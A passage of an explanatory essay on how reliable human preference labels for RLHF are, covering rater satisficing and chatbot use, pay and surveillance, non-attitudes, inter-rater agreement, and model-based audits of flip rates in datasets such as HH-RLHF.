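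Completion speed is a poor guide to which participants are using a chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed chatbot use, and 28 of those 44 mentioned unusually fast completion as a sign. But the participants Xu and Malkin flagged took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, though the difference was not statistically significant.

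Chatbot use is even harder to detect in preference labels than in written answers, because the rater doesn't submit any text. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing workers with one another after accounting for a chatbot's labels on the same items. If two raters copy the same chatbot, they agree perfectly, but the chatbot's labels explain all of that agreement. Careful raters sometimes agree with each other and disagree with the chatbot, which is evidence that they looked at the responses themselves.

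A chatbot's choice may match the rater's careful judgment more often than a tired guess would. But raters who consult the same chatbot will repeat its mistakes, so collecting more labels from them does not average those mistakes out. The developer also pays human rates for a label it could have generated itself for much less.

These measurements date from before browser agents, programs that can operate a web page by themselves, became widely available. Xu and Malkin found none among their participants. When they tested agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to complete surveys meant for people, but raters determined to cheat may find tools that don't refuse.

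### Pay and working conditions

Motivation depends partly on the job. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* relays an *Inc.* investigation of Scale AI, a large data-labeling company. According to internal documents, contributors to a project for Google between March 2023 and April 2024 submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot. Former contractors said many spammers were still paid because there were too few people to catch them, and some returned after a ban by disguising their location. Scale disputes the story and says it had safeguards to remove spam before customers received the data. The problem described on this one project is serious, but the published details don't include the share of work that was bad, so they can't be used to set a value for λ.

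Pay in this industry varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes pay for experts. At the low end, AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* records complaints from American data workers about low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear standards for judging their work. In Krosnick's terms, low wages reduce motivation, while time pressure and poor training make the task harder.

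The studies that Beck reviews offer little evidence that higher pay remedies satisficing. Several found that better pay attracts more work without clearly improving its quality. Bonuses for good performance raised quality in one study but not in three others. Beck suggests that the bonuses may have been too small or that people were already doing their best.

The way piece rates work may be another reason. At 50 cents per comparison, a rater who spends three minutes on each pair earns $10 an hour, while one who takes 20 seconds and judges by length earns $90. Doubling the rate gives them $20 and $180, so rushing still pays nine times as much. Hourly pay removes this incentive but gives raters a reason to work slowly, not necessarily carefully. Besides fairness, there is still a practical reason to pay raters decently. Beck cites a study of a Mechanical Turk forum whose members thought it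 more acceptable to exploit badly paid tasks, for instance by putting in less effort.

Companies can also watch raters more closely. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes to detect chatbot use, but this can be intrusive. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries about Scale's Outlier platform, which has more than 900,000 freelancers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Scale replied that it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent, as EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports. Companies can also penalize the wrong people. *Business Insider* found Scale files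 that marked some workers as cheating and described others as mistakenly banned, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

### Making careful answers easier

Survey researchers have long argued about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Some think it invites people to avoid forming an opinion, while others think that forcing an answer from someone who has none produces worse data. In a labeling experiment cited by Eckman and colleagues, half of the participants had a "don't know" button. Fewer than 3% of them chose it, and offering it did not affect the overall distribution of labels. A tie button on a preference task would probably get more use, because two responses are often about equally good. It is worth offering because a forced choice turns indifference into a label that looks like a real preference. Separate buttons for "about the same"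 and "I can't judge this" would also help developers find pairs that need a more qualified rater.

Shorter sessions are a sensible precaution, though the direct evidence for them is limited. Survey respondents take more shortcuts as a questionnaire gets longer, and Beck's studies found a small change in labeling over time. Xu and Malkin saw no increase in chatbot use when they doubled the length of their survey on Prolific, but even the longer version took only about ten minutes, and many raters work for hours. Eckman and colleagues also suggest prompting raters who click through screens too quickly. In surveys, such prompts slowed people down without making them quit, but a slower rater may just wait before clicking instead of reading more carefully.

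Training and clearer questions make the task easier. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of getting people to judge by a particular rule. Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, losing a point for each move and gaining points for coins and for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short paths. One rule, partial return, favors the path that collected more points. The other, regret, favors the path that gives up fewer points relative to the best possible play, so it also counts what the vehicle could still earn from where it stops.

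The table shows the share of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the intervention group.

| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each path's value under the rule | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training people to apply the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing participants the values worked best, but it requires knowing the correct rewards, and developers who knew those would not need raters. Training is more practical. Participants learned to calculate the relevant quantity, practiced on example pairs and received feedback on their choices. For the rewording, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate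 outcomes made a significant difference. The groups were small, with about 40 people each for showing the values, ten for training and nine for rewording.

These percentages measure how often answers matched a rule, not how much effort people made. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded participants who failed checks of comprehension and attention, so their results mostly concern people who were already trying. Training can also teach people to apply a rule that they don't fully accept. On a seven-point scale, where 7 meant "always agreed", people trained on partial return rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, while those trained on regret averaged 6.3. Developers who train raters this way should ask the raters whether they agree with the rule. Otherwise, developers may mistake obedience to the rule for the raters' own preferences.

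Training can tire people. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a rule in the delivery game and then tested them in an unfamiliar space game, agreement with partial return rose from 60% to 86%, but agreement with regret stayed at about 73%. People trained on regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at applying the rule. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to mental fatigue, but also note that the control group already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement. If fatigue was the cause, a long course on a complicated rule could lead people to take the shortcuts it was meant to prevent. It would be better to start with a few worked examples and a simpler question.

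## Telling errors from weak preferences and real disagreement

Suppose two raters, Ruth and Omar, compare the egg answers. Ruth marks A, the short one, as more helpful. Omar marks B, which has the history of breakfast and the note on altitude. Omar may have flipped his label by mistake, in which case a developer would want to correct or drop it, or he may really think B is more helpful, in which case the label belongs in the data.

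Omar and Ruth's disagreement has at least six possible explanations. Omar may have preferred A and clicked on the wrong response, which is a polarity error. He may have satisficed by picking the longer answer without reading either. He may have read both and had no view because he never boils eggs, but the screen required a choice. Survey researchers call an answer given without a real view a non-attitude. He may have formed a view on the spot, judging the answers on completeness because the altitude note was the last thing he read. On another day, the history of breakfast might have annoyed him into choosing A. He may have taken "helpful" to mean "informative" while Ruth took it to mean "quick to use". Or they may understand the question the same way and want different things from an answer.

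The idea of non-attitudes goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others later showed that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever seems relevant at that moment. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply both ideas to preference data and argue that developers should check whether labels reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

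### What further answers can reveal

A developer could show Omar the pair again, reword the question, swap the positions of A and B, or ask other people. The table gives the likely results if Omar first chose B and most careful raters prefer A.

| Why Omar chose B | Same pair later | Reworded question | Sides swapped | Other raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slip of the hand | A | A | A | Mostly A |
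| Reads the scale backwards | B | A, if the new wording is clearer | B | Mostly A, and they contradict him on most other pairs |
| Clicks at random | A or B | A or B | A or B | Agree with him half the time |
| Goes by length | B | B | B | Hurried raters also choose B |
| Has no view | A or B | May follow the wording | May follow the side | People without a view split |
| Built a view on the spot | Often B, sometimes A | A, if the wording stresses brevity | May change with reading order | Split by what they noticed |
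| Reads "helpful" differently | B | A, if the question asks which is quicker to use | B | B from those who read it his way |
| Wants more detail | B | B | B | B from those who share his taste |

Several of these causes lead to the same answers. Someone who reads the scale backwards, someone who goes by length and someone who values detail may all choose B every time, whichever side it is on, so consistent answers don't prove that a label is good. Other pairs can help tell these raters apart. If the longer response is plainly wrong, a rater who values detail will reject it, but one who goes by length will still choose it. A rater who reads the scale backwards will get nearly all the obvious pairs wrong. Omar's reading of "helpful" is also stable, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency checks cannot detect such differences. A developer would have to ask Omar what he took the word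 to mean, or ask about speed and completeness separately.

Unstable answers are ambiguous too. Suppose Omar has a weak preference for A and chooses it 75% of the time. Two of his answers to this pair then match with probability

0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%.

Now suppose he always prefers A when he reads, but clicks at random half the time. He again chooses A 75% of the time, and two of his answers to the same pair again match 62.5% of the time. We can't tell these cases apart by repeating this pair, however many times we do it. We can by adding pairs with an obvious answer, provided that he clicks at random on those too. But raters satisfice more on hard pairs, so he could answer every obvious pair carefully and still guess on this one. A rater with no preference between the two responses may guess in the same way.

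Rewording tests need a baseline for a similar reason. Someone who clicks at random will fail the test without being sensitive to wording. If Omar changes his answer on 20% of exact repeats and 30% of reworded repeats, only the extra ten percentage points can be attributed to the wording.

### Contradictory scores in two datasets

Few public datasets contain repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two that have some similar ones. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses with a slider. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find similar items scored by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms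 (36%).

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were identical. The researchers read these and classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as preferences constructed on the spot, four (9%) as mistakes in doing the task, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to the same response, which only repeated the prompt.

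The 673 PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. For these pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 comparisons (17%), and one rater gave 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful. Raters scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 31 of 392 comparisons (8%).

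These 78 cases, 12% of the total, are better evidence of inconsistency than the 36% figure, which counts any difference of 15 points, even between prompts that deserve different scores. The breakdown in Ghafouri and colleagues' appendix implies that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored the more harmful prompt higher, as expected. The supposedly equivalent prompts may also differ in how harmful they are, because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt at different levels of harm and kept up to two of them.

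The PRISM figure has a similar problem. Nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the rest, the rater may have noticed a real difference between two similar answers.

The 15-point threshold is about one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's own scores, which is a reasonable choice for finding large changes, but it does not measure whether the rater's preference flips. If Omar scores A at 72 and B at 65 one day, then 52 and 45 the next, both scores have moved by 20 points and he still prefers A. An eight-point drop in A's score alone would reverse the label.

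### A typical rater at 56%?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, although only 20% of all pairs were inconsistent. Both figures can be correct in principle, because the overall rate gives more weight to raters with many pairs. For example, if two raters are each inconsistent on two of their three pairs and a third rater is consistent on all 14 of theirs, the overall rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%, while the median rater's rate is 67%.

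The 56% median more likely comes from a larger pool of pairs. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683, and 55% of them are inconsistent. The size of this pool suggests that it includes different responses to the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues collected 8,011 conversations, each opening with up to four responses, and four responses make six pairs, for a total of about 48,000. If the pool came from these pairs, many of the "inconsistent" raters were scoring better responses higher. The 56% is not a reliable measure of how often people contradict themselves.

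### How far the 44 cases go

The 57% is a share of 44 repeats that were already inconsistent, so it doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 71%. Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted the repeats themselves, partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classed all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, which is unsurprising given that criterion and does little to confirm the categories.

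Satisficing could explain many of the same cases. A rater who thinks a reply to "Hello" isn't worth rating carefully may put the slider anywhere. Four of the nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started there, the raters may not have moved it.

Some of the repeated ratings may not have been made on separate occasions either. After the opening turn, PRISM's raters scored two responses from the same model in each turn, and for a simple greeting these could be identical. A rater who sees the same text twice may assume they are supposed to find a difference, in which case the different scores would reflect a flaw in the task rather than a change of mind over time. Still, scores of 10 and 100 for the same greeting are unlikely to reflect careful judgment.

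### Inconsistency and harm scores

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency also biases the results. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and gave each rater an inconsistency ratio:

variance of the rater's scores within a theme ÷ variance expected if the same number of that rater's scores were drawn at random.

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across all prompts. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the rest, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues drew groups of five raters and recorded whether the majority scored each prompt above 50. They report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority result for 18.6% of prompts.

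That percentage is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which counts 17 changed verdicts, or 11% of 150 prompts. Keeping only the *less* consistent raters changed 11 verdicts. Together these make 28, or 18.7%, so the reported percentage may combine the two counts. PluriHarms also includes many borderline prompts by design, and on those a small shift in scores can change the verdict.

A bigger problem is that the ratio does not directly measure self-contradiction, because a theme can contain both mild and extreme prompts. Someone who scores an ordinary privacy question at 10 and a request to stalk a person at 90 gets a high ratio for telling them apart, while someone who scores both at 90 gets a low ratio and a higher average. Part of the link could therefore come from people who regard whole topics as harmful.

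Careless answers could also produce the link. Random clicks average about 50 regardless of theme, so they push the ratio toward 1, and they lower the harm score wherever careful raters average more than 50. Someone who always clicks near the middle also ends up with a ratio near 1, because their scores vary as little across themes as within them.

A rough calculation suggests that carelessness could explain about half of the observed gap. Li and colleagues included three plainly benign prompts, which received an average score of 6.6. If careful raters gave these 0 and careless answers averaged 50, at most about 13% of the answers were careless. If the same share applies to every prompt, all the careless answers come from the less consistent half of raters, and careful raters average 75, then 26% of that half's answers are careless. This lowers the half's average by 26% × 25, or about 7 points.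 The effect would be larger if people took less care on difficult prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items, and that it varies with wording and content. Li and colleagues excluded the eight people who failed any of three attention checks, so probably none of the remaining raters clicked at random throughout. But in the check they give as an example, raters must enter a score between 40 and 60, so someone who always clicks near the middle would pass. A rater who clicks at random on a fifth of items would pass three such checks about 60% of the time. Satisficing could also make inconsistency vary with content, since people take more shortcuts on harder questions.

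Less consistent raters gave lower harm scores, which is a good reason not to assume that errors cancel out, but only weak evidence that the lower scores were wrong. Developers can't easily avoid recruiting these raters, because demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model.

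### The case for keeping disagreement

Other researchers worry more that developers will discard real opinions. The computational linguist Barbara Plank has long argued that variation in labels is information worth keeping. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, count early work by Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014) as part of this tradition.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for causes of disagreement in two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

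| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response, such as invented facts | 14% | 24% |

The remaining causes were taste in creative writing, technical complexity and several kinds of disagreement over refusals. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not rater error.

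The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the raters. Their list has no category for a misclick or an unread response. If Omar had clicked on B at random, a reader of the egg pair would probably still have attributed the disagreement to length. Three of the researchers also compared their classifications on another 50 examples from each dataset and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.59 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

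Errors alone can create a lot of apparent disagreement. Suppose four careful raters would all choose A, but each label has a 10% chance of being flipped. All four labels match with probability 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴ ≈ 66%, so about 34% of such pairs would show disagreement. That is not far below the 39% disagreement rate in MultiPref.

PluriHarms provides better evidence that disagreement contains information. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a language model, 100 of a person's harm scores and had it predict that person's scores on the other 50 prompts. Its predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it saw the group's average scores instead. Random clicks can't be predicted from a person's other clicks, so some of the disagreement must come from stable differences between people. These may be differences in values, but they could also be habits, such as using only the top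 half of the scale.

To preserve disagreement in training, Zhang and colleagues built reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. One version predicts a mean and a variance, so a response that some people love and others hate can have the same mean as a mediocre one but a larger variance. This model picked the preferred response about as accurately as a standard Bradley–Terry model and was better at recognizing contested pairs. On a measure of that ability where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, while standard models scored slightly below 0.5. The improvement is modest, and a large variance could come from either a split in opinion or careless clicking, with no way to tell which from the variance itself.

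Kraus and Kroll take a middle position, arguing that how to treat disagreement depends on the question. When people count how often a name appears in a document, there is one correct answer, so disagreement is noise. But when they judge whether a remark is sexist, their experiences and beliefs are part of what the researcher wants to measure. Such judgments also contain noise, so Kraus and Kroll recommend using clear instructions, practice rounds and short sessions to reduce it before interpreting the disagreement.

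They also warn against using ever more detailed definitions to force agreement. In one study of television violence, researchers achieved high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Similarly, defining "helpful" as "contains the most information" might make Ruth and Omar agree on B without showing which answer people want.

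### What to do with Omar's label

Suppose ten raters compare the egg answers. Seven choose A, and Omar and two others choose B. A developer who treats disagreement as noise records A as chosen by majority vote and discards Omar's label. Zhang and colleagues would keep all ten labels so that the reward model can learn that raters disagree.

Ghafouri and colleagues would first test whether Omar's answer stays the same when the question is repeated and reworded. If it did, they would keep the label as a real minority view. If it changed without any apparent basis for a preference, they would exclude it or give it less weight. If it depended on the wording, they would try to improve the question. Under Kraus and Kroll's approach, the developer would separate the factual question of whether six minutes produces a soft yolk from the question of whether a note on altitude is worth the extra reading.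 A wrong answer to the first needs correcting, but both answers to the second can stand.

Any test of Omar's label should also cover the raters who chose A. Suppose four of the ten raters clicked at random, two choosing A and two choosing B. The six careful raters favor A by 5 to 1, or 83%. If a developer checks only the raters who chose B and removes the two careless labels, the split becomes 7 to 1, or 88%, which overstates how much the careful raters agree.

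## How often labels are wrong

Nobody can measure the flip rate of a preference dataset directly, so researchers compare raters with one another, ask the same rater again, or have AI models check the labels. Their figures range from a few percent to more than a third, largely because these methods measure different things.

### Agreement between raters

Suppose that all careful raters would give the same answer to a pair, and that each rater flips it with probability ε, independently of the others. Two raters agree if both labels are correct or both are flips, which happens with probability

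(1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε).

Writing A for the agreement rate and solving for ε gives

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement on HH-RLHF, which the formula converts into a flip rate of 24.5%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained on human preferences. It reports 72.6% agreement between the raters who produced the training data, which gives a flip rate of 16.4%.

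The 63% figure measures how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with hired raters, not how often hired raters agreed with each other. If the researchers made no errors, every disagreement would be a rater's flip, and the raters' flip rate would be 37%. The comparison also covered only about 320 examples, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 68%. Even if both groups had the same error rate, that range would allow flip rates from 20% to 30%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was poor, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

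Other published rates are mostly higher. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters compared summaries of Reddit posts. For *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The last column of the table shows what ε would be if every disagreement came from independent flips.

| Task | Who was compared | Agreement | Implied ε |
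|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Researchers and raters | 63% | 24.5% |
| InstructGPT, training data | Raters | 72.6% | 16.4% |
| InstructGPT, separate group | Raters | 77.3% | 13.1% |
| Reddit summaries | Raters | 72% | 16.8% |
| Reddit summaries | Researchers | 73% | 16.1% |
| RMB, helpfulness | Students | 70% | 18.4% |
| RMB, harmlessness | Students | 86% | 7.6% |

The researchers on the summary project agreed with each other about as often as the hired raters did. They presumably understood the task and had reason to take it seriously, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of their disagreements. Many of the summaries were probably close in quality. Agreement on that project ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Agreement also varies by type of task. *HREF* (2024), which compared each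 rater's choices with those of the others, found rates from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 categories of instruction.

Close pairs can produce these figures even when raters make no errors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two careful raters each choose A with probability p = σ(Δ), where Δ is the reward gap, so they agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). This is the same formula, with 1 − p, the share of careful raters who prefer B, in place of ε. Careful raters would agree 63% of the time if every pair had a reward gap of 1.13, and 72.6% of the time if every gap were 1.63.

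Collecting more labels per pair does not necessarily distinguish labeling errors from real disagreement between raters. On the summary project, taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent flips at the implied rate would increase it to about 78%, but so would careful raters who split 83 to 17 on every pair.

Studies that drop ties, as the summary project did, will report higher agreement than studies that count a tie against a preference as a disagreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same answer only 44% of the time, but they chose opposite sides only 10% of the time. Most of their disagreements involved a tie. The formula has no solution for 44%, because two people choosing at random between two options would agree half the time.

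The problems so far suggest that the implied flip rates are too high, but the rates can also be too low, because raters sometimes make the same mistakes. Two raters who always pick the longer response agree on every pair, however many of their labels are flips. Code that reverses every label in a file also leaves agreement unchanged. A confusing question can have a similar effect. In an early version of Bai and colleagues' task, raters tried to provoke harmful behavior but had to pick the *least* harmful response. Bai and colleagues say this often led to data collection errors, but they don't give a count. Raters who misread the question in the same way would have agreed with each other.

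The formula also underestimates the flip rate when errors cluster on certain pairs. If raters guess on half of the pairs and make no errors on the rest, they agree 75% of the time. The formula converts that into a flip rate of 15%, but the real rate is 25%.

### Asking the same rater again

Asking the same person a question twice rules out differences of taste between people as a cause of disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one of the few tests of this kind on preference labels. Participants compared pairs of model-written responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. The model had used personal information about the participant to write one response in each pair but not the other. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. These were direct choices, unlike the repeated scores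 in PRISM and PluriHarms.

The participants preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 repeats, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". Weak preferences should be less stable, but with so few repeats the 15-point difference could be due to chance.

If both answers contain independent flips, 68% consistency implies a flip rate (ε) of 20%. However, participants could also answer "about the same", and a repeat counted as consistent only if the participant preferred the same response both times. Moving from "A slightly better" to "about the same" therefore counted as inconsistent, though it is not a reversal. The published counts do not separate the two. In the main study, 18% of judgments were ties. If the same was true of the repeats, about 14 of the 24 inconsistent answers were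 ties and only ten were reversals. Among repeats that favored a side, consistency would then be 84% and the implied flip rate about 9%.

Small movements on a scale can be common even when reversals are rare. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses from 1 to 5, then re-rated some pairs after a long delay, with the responses in the opposite order. They gave the same overall score in 16 of 24 cases. The average change was 0.33 points, so the other eight scores each moved by exactly one point. Similarity is probably easier to judge than preference, so this result doesn't show that preference labels are equally stable.

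Having a rater label the same item twice misses any error the rater makes both times, such as reading the scale backwards. It can also count a real change of mind as an error, especially if the labels are several days apart. A shorter delay would reduce that problem, but the rater might then remember the first answer and repeat it without rereading.

A reward model's accuracy can exceed participants' consistency, because a consistency check compares two answers, either of which can be a flip. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the participants' 73.9% consistency. If that consistency comes from a flip rate of about 15%, a model that always predicted the careful answer would match about 85% of the labels.

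### Having models check the labels

Checking an entire dataset with AI models costs much less than having people relabel it. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each seeing the data in a different order. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average reward gap was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the response the rater had rejected higher, even though they had trained on those labels.

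Wang and colleagues then divided the training data into tenths according to the average gap and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on a validation set, and flipping the labels in those tenths improved the models' accuracy. Models trained on the next two tenths did about as well as guessing, and many of the response pairs in those tenths were near-ties. In one pair, the user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running they are interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for.

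The 25% can include disagreement between careful raters as well as errors, so it is not an error rate. If careful raters split 75 to 25 on every pair, 25% of the labels would conflict with a perfect reward model's rankings even though none was a flip. The improvement after flipping is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the lowest tenths contain, by construction, the labels that conflict most with the general pattern in the data. Reversing them makes them fit that pattern, whether they were errors or minority views.

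GPT-4, a more independent check, agreed with only 16.4% of the labels on the 500 validation pairs with the lowest gaps, compared with 54.4% for pairs with gaps near zero and 95.6% for the 500 with the highest. This is good evidence that many labels at the very bottom are wrong or at least unusual, but it is only weak evidence about the rest of the 25%.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, applied the same idea to whole datasets. They trained a reward model on the original labels and flipped every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the Reddit summary data. They then trained chatbots on the original and the flipped labels using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. Another AI model compared the chatbots' answers with a baseline's. Flipping increased the win rate from 51.0% to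 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries.

The HH-RLHF improvement is large enough to take seriously, but the other improvement could be chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. This is plausible, but the judge was also a model and may tend to favor the same responses as the reward model. The researchers used the flipped labels as the correct human answers in the rest of their experiments, so their "human" baseline included a reward model's corrections.

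### Faulty records and random ones

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed audit of HH-RLHF, which includes a random comparison group. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, they looked for labels that conflict with those on similar prompts. For each of 160,800 training pairs, they measured the probability a language model assigned to the recorded label, then measured it again after showing the model a similar pair with its label, using 15 such neighbors one at a time. They flagged the 8,500 pairs (5.3%) whose neighbors had the most unusual effect on that probability. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each flagged pair with the neighbor that contradicted it most and judge whether either label was objectively wrong.

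Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 41% of these comparisons. After removing duplicates, Song and colleagues had 3,873 faulty records. In one example from a parallel audit of the test data, a user has had a few drinks and thinks they are fine to drive. The rater preferred a response suggesting that the user try driving first to find out over one that recommended taking a bus or an Uber.

Neither figure is the overall rate of wrong labels. The 41% comes from pairs that Song and colleagues selected because they looked suspicious, and a comparison counts toward it if either of its two labels is wrong. Dividing 3,873 by 160,800 gives 2.4%, but this treats nearly all the unexamined labels as correct.

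Gemini classified the flagged record as faulty in 32.4% of cases, compared with 14.9% of 1,490 records chosen at random. If the random rate held across the whole dataset, about 24,000 records would be faulty, six times the number found. In a smaller check, the rate was 19.7% among 350 random records and 12.0% among records that the method had never flagged. The flagging method is therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but it misses most of the labels that Gemini would reject.

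The random rate of 15–20% is the closest any of these audits comes to a prevalence, but it measures how often one model flags a record after seeing it beside a neighbor chosen to contradict it. That rate varies by model. On 448 comparisons from the test data, Gemini found a contradiction in 38.4%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in 35.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 25.2%. Any two of them agreed on 60% to 68% of the comparisons, compared with about 53% to 57% expected by chance at those rates. Gemini by itself identified 191 faulty test records, while all three models agreed on only 38. If requiring all three models to agree reduced the random rate in the same proportion, it would fall from 15% to about 3%.

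Song and colleagues also retrained a chatbot after flipping the labels that Gemini considered reversed and deleting pairs of records in which both labels were bad. Its accuracy on the original test labels rose from 68.45% to 68.96%, though another run with an earlier version of the training code reached only 68.55%. On 142 test labels that the audit had reversed, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 70.4%, a difference of two pairs. Repeating the experiment with five runs on each version of the data gave a more reliable gain of 3.6 points on those 142 labels, but only 0.15 points on the whole corrected test set. Changing about 2% of the training labels could hardly have had a large effect, so these results don't show whether the error rate among the remaining labels is much higher.

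### When the model is wrong and the rater is right

Model audits can count minority views as errors. A label that conflicts with its neighbors may have been flipped by mistake, or it may come from someone who wants something different from a chatbot. Song and colleagues found that a model in training learned the opposite of many labels Gemini had rejected. This confirms that these labels conflict with the rest of the data, but it doesn't show that they are mistakes, because a sincere minority view would conflict with the data too.

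Some of Gemini's instructions made such mistakes more likely. They told it to put harmlessness before helpfulness, but in nearly three quarters of HH-RLHF, raters had to choose the more helpful and honest response. Gemini could therefore mark a rater wrong for following their own instructions and preferring a useful answer to a refusal. Song and colleagues also list rewarding "preachy" responses and unnecessary clarifying questions as faults, but these are partly matters of taste. The drunk-driving label is much harder to defend, though the rater may have just judged badly. It would be a flip only if they mixed up the question or clicked carelessly.

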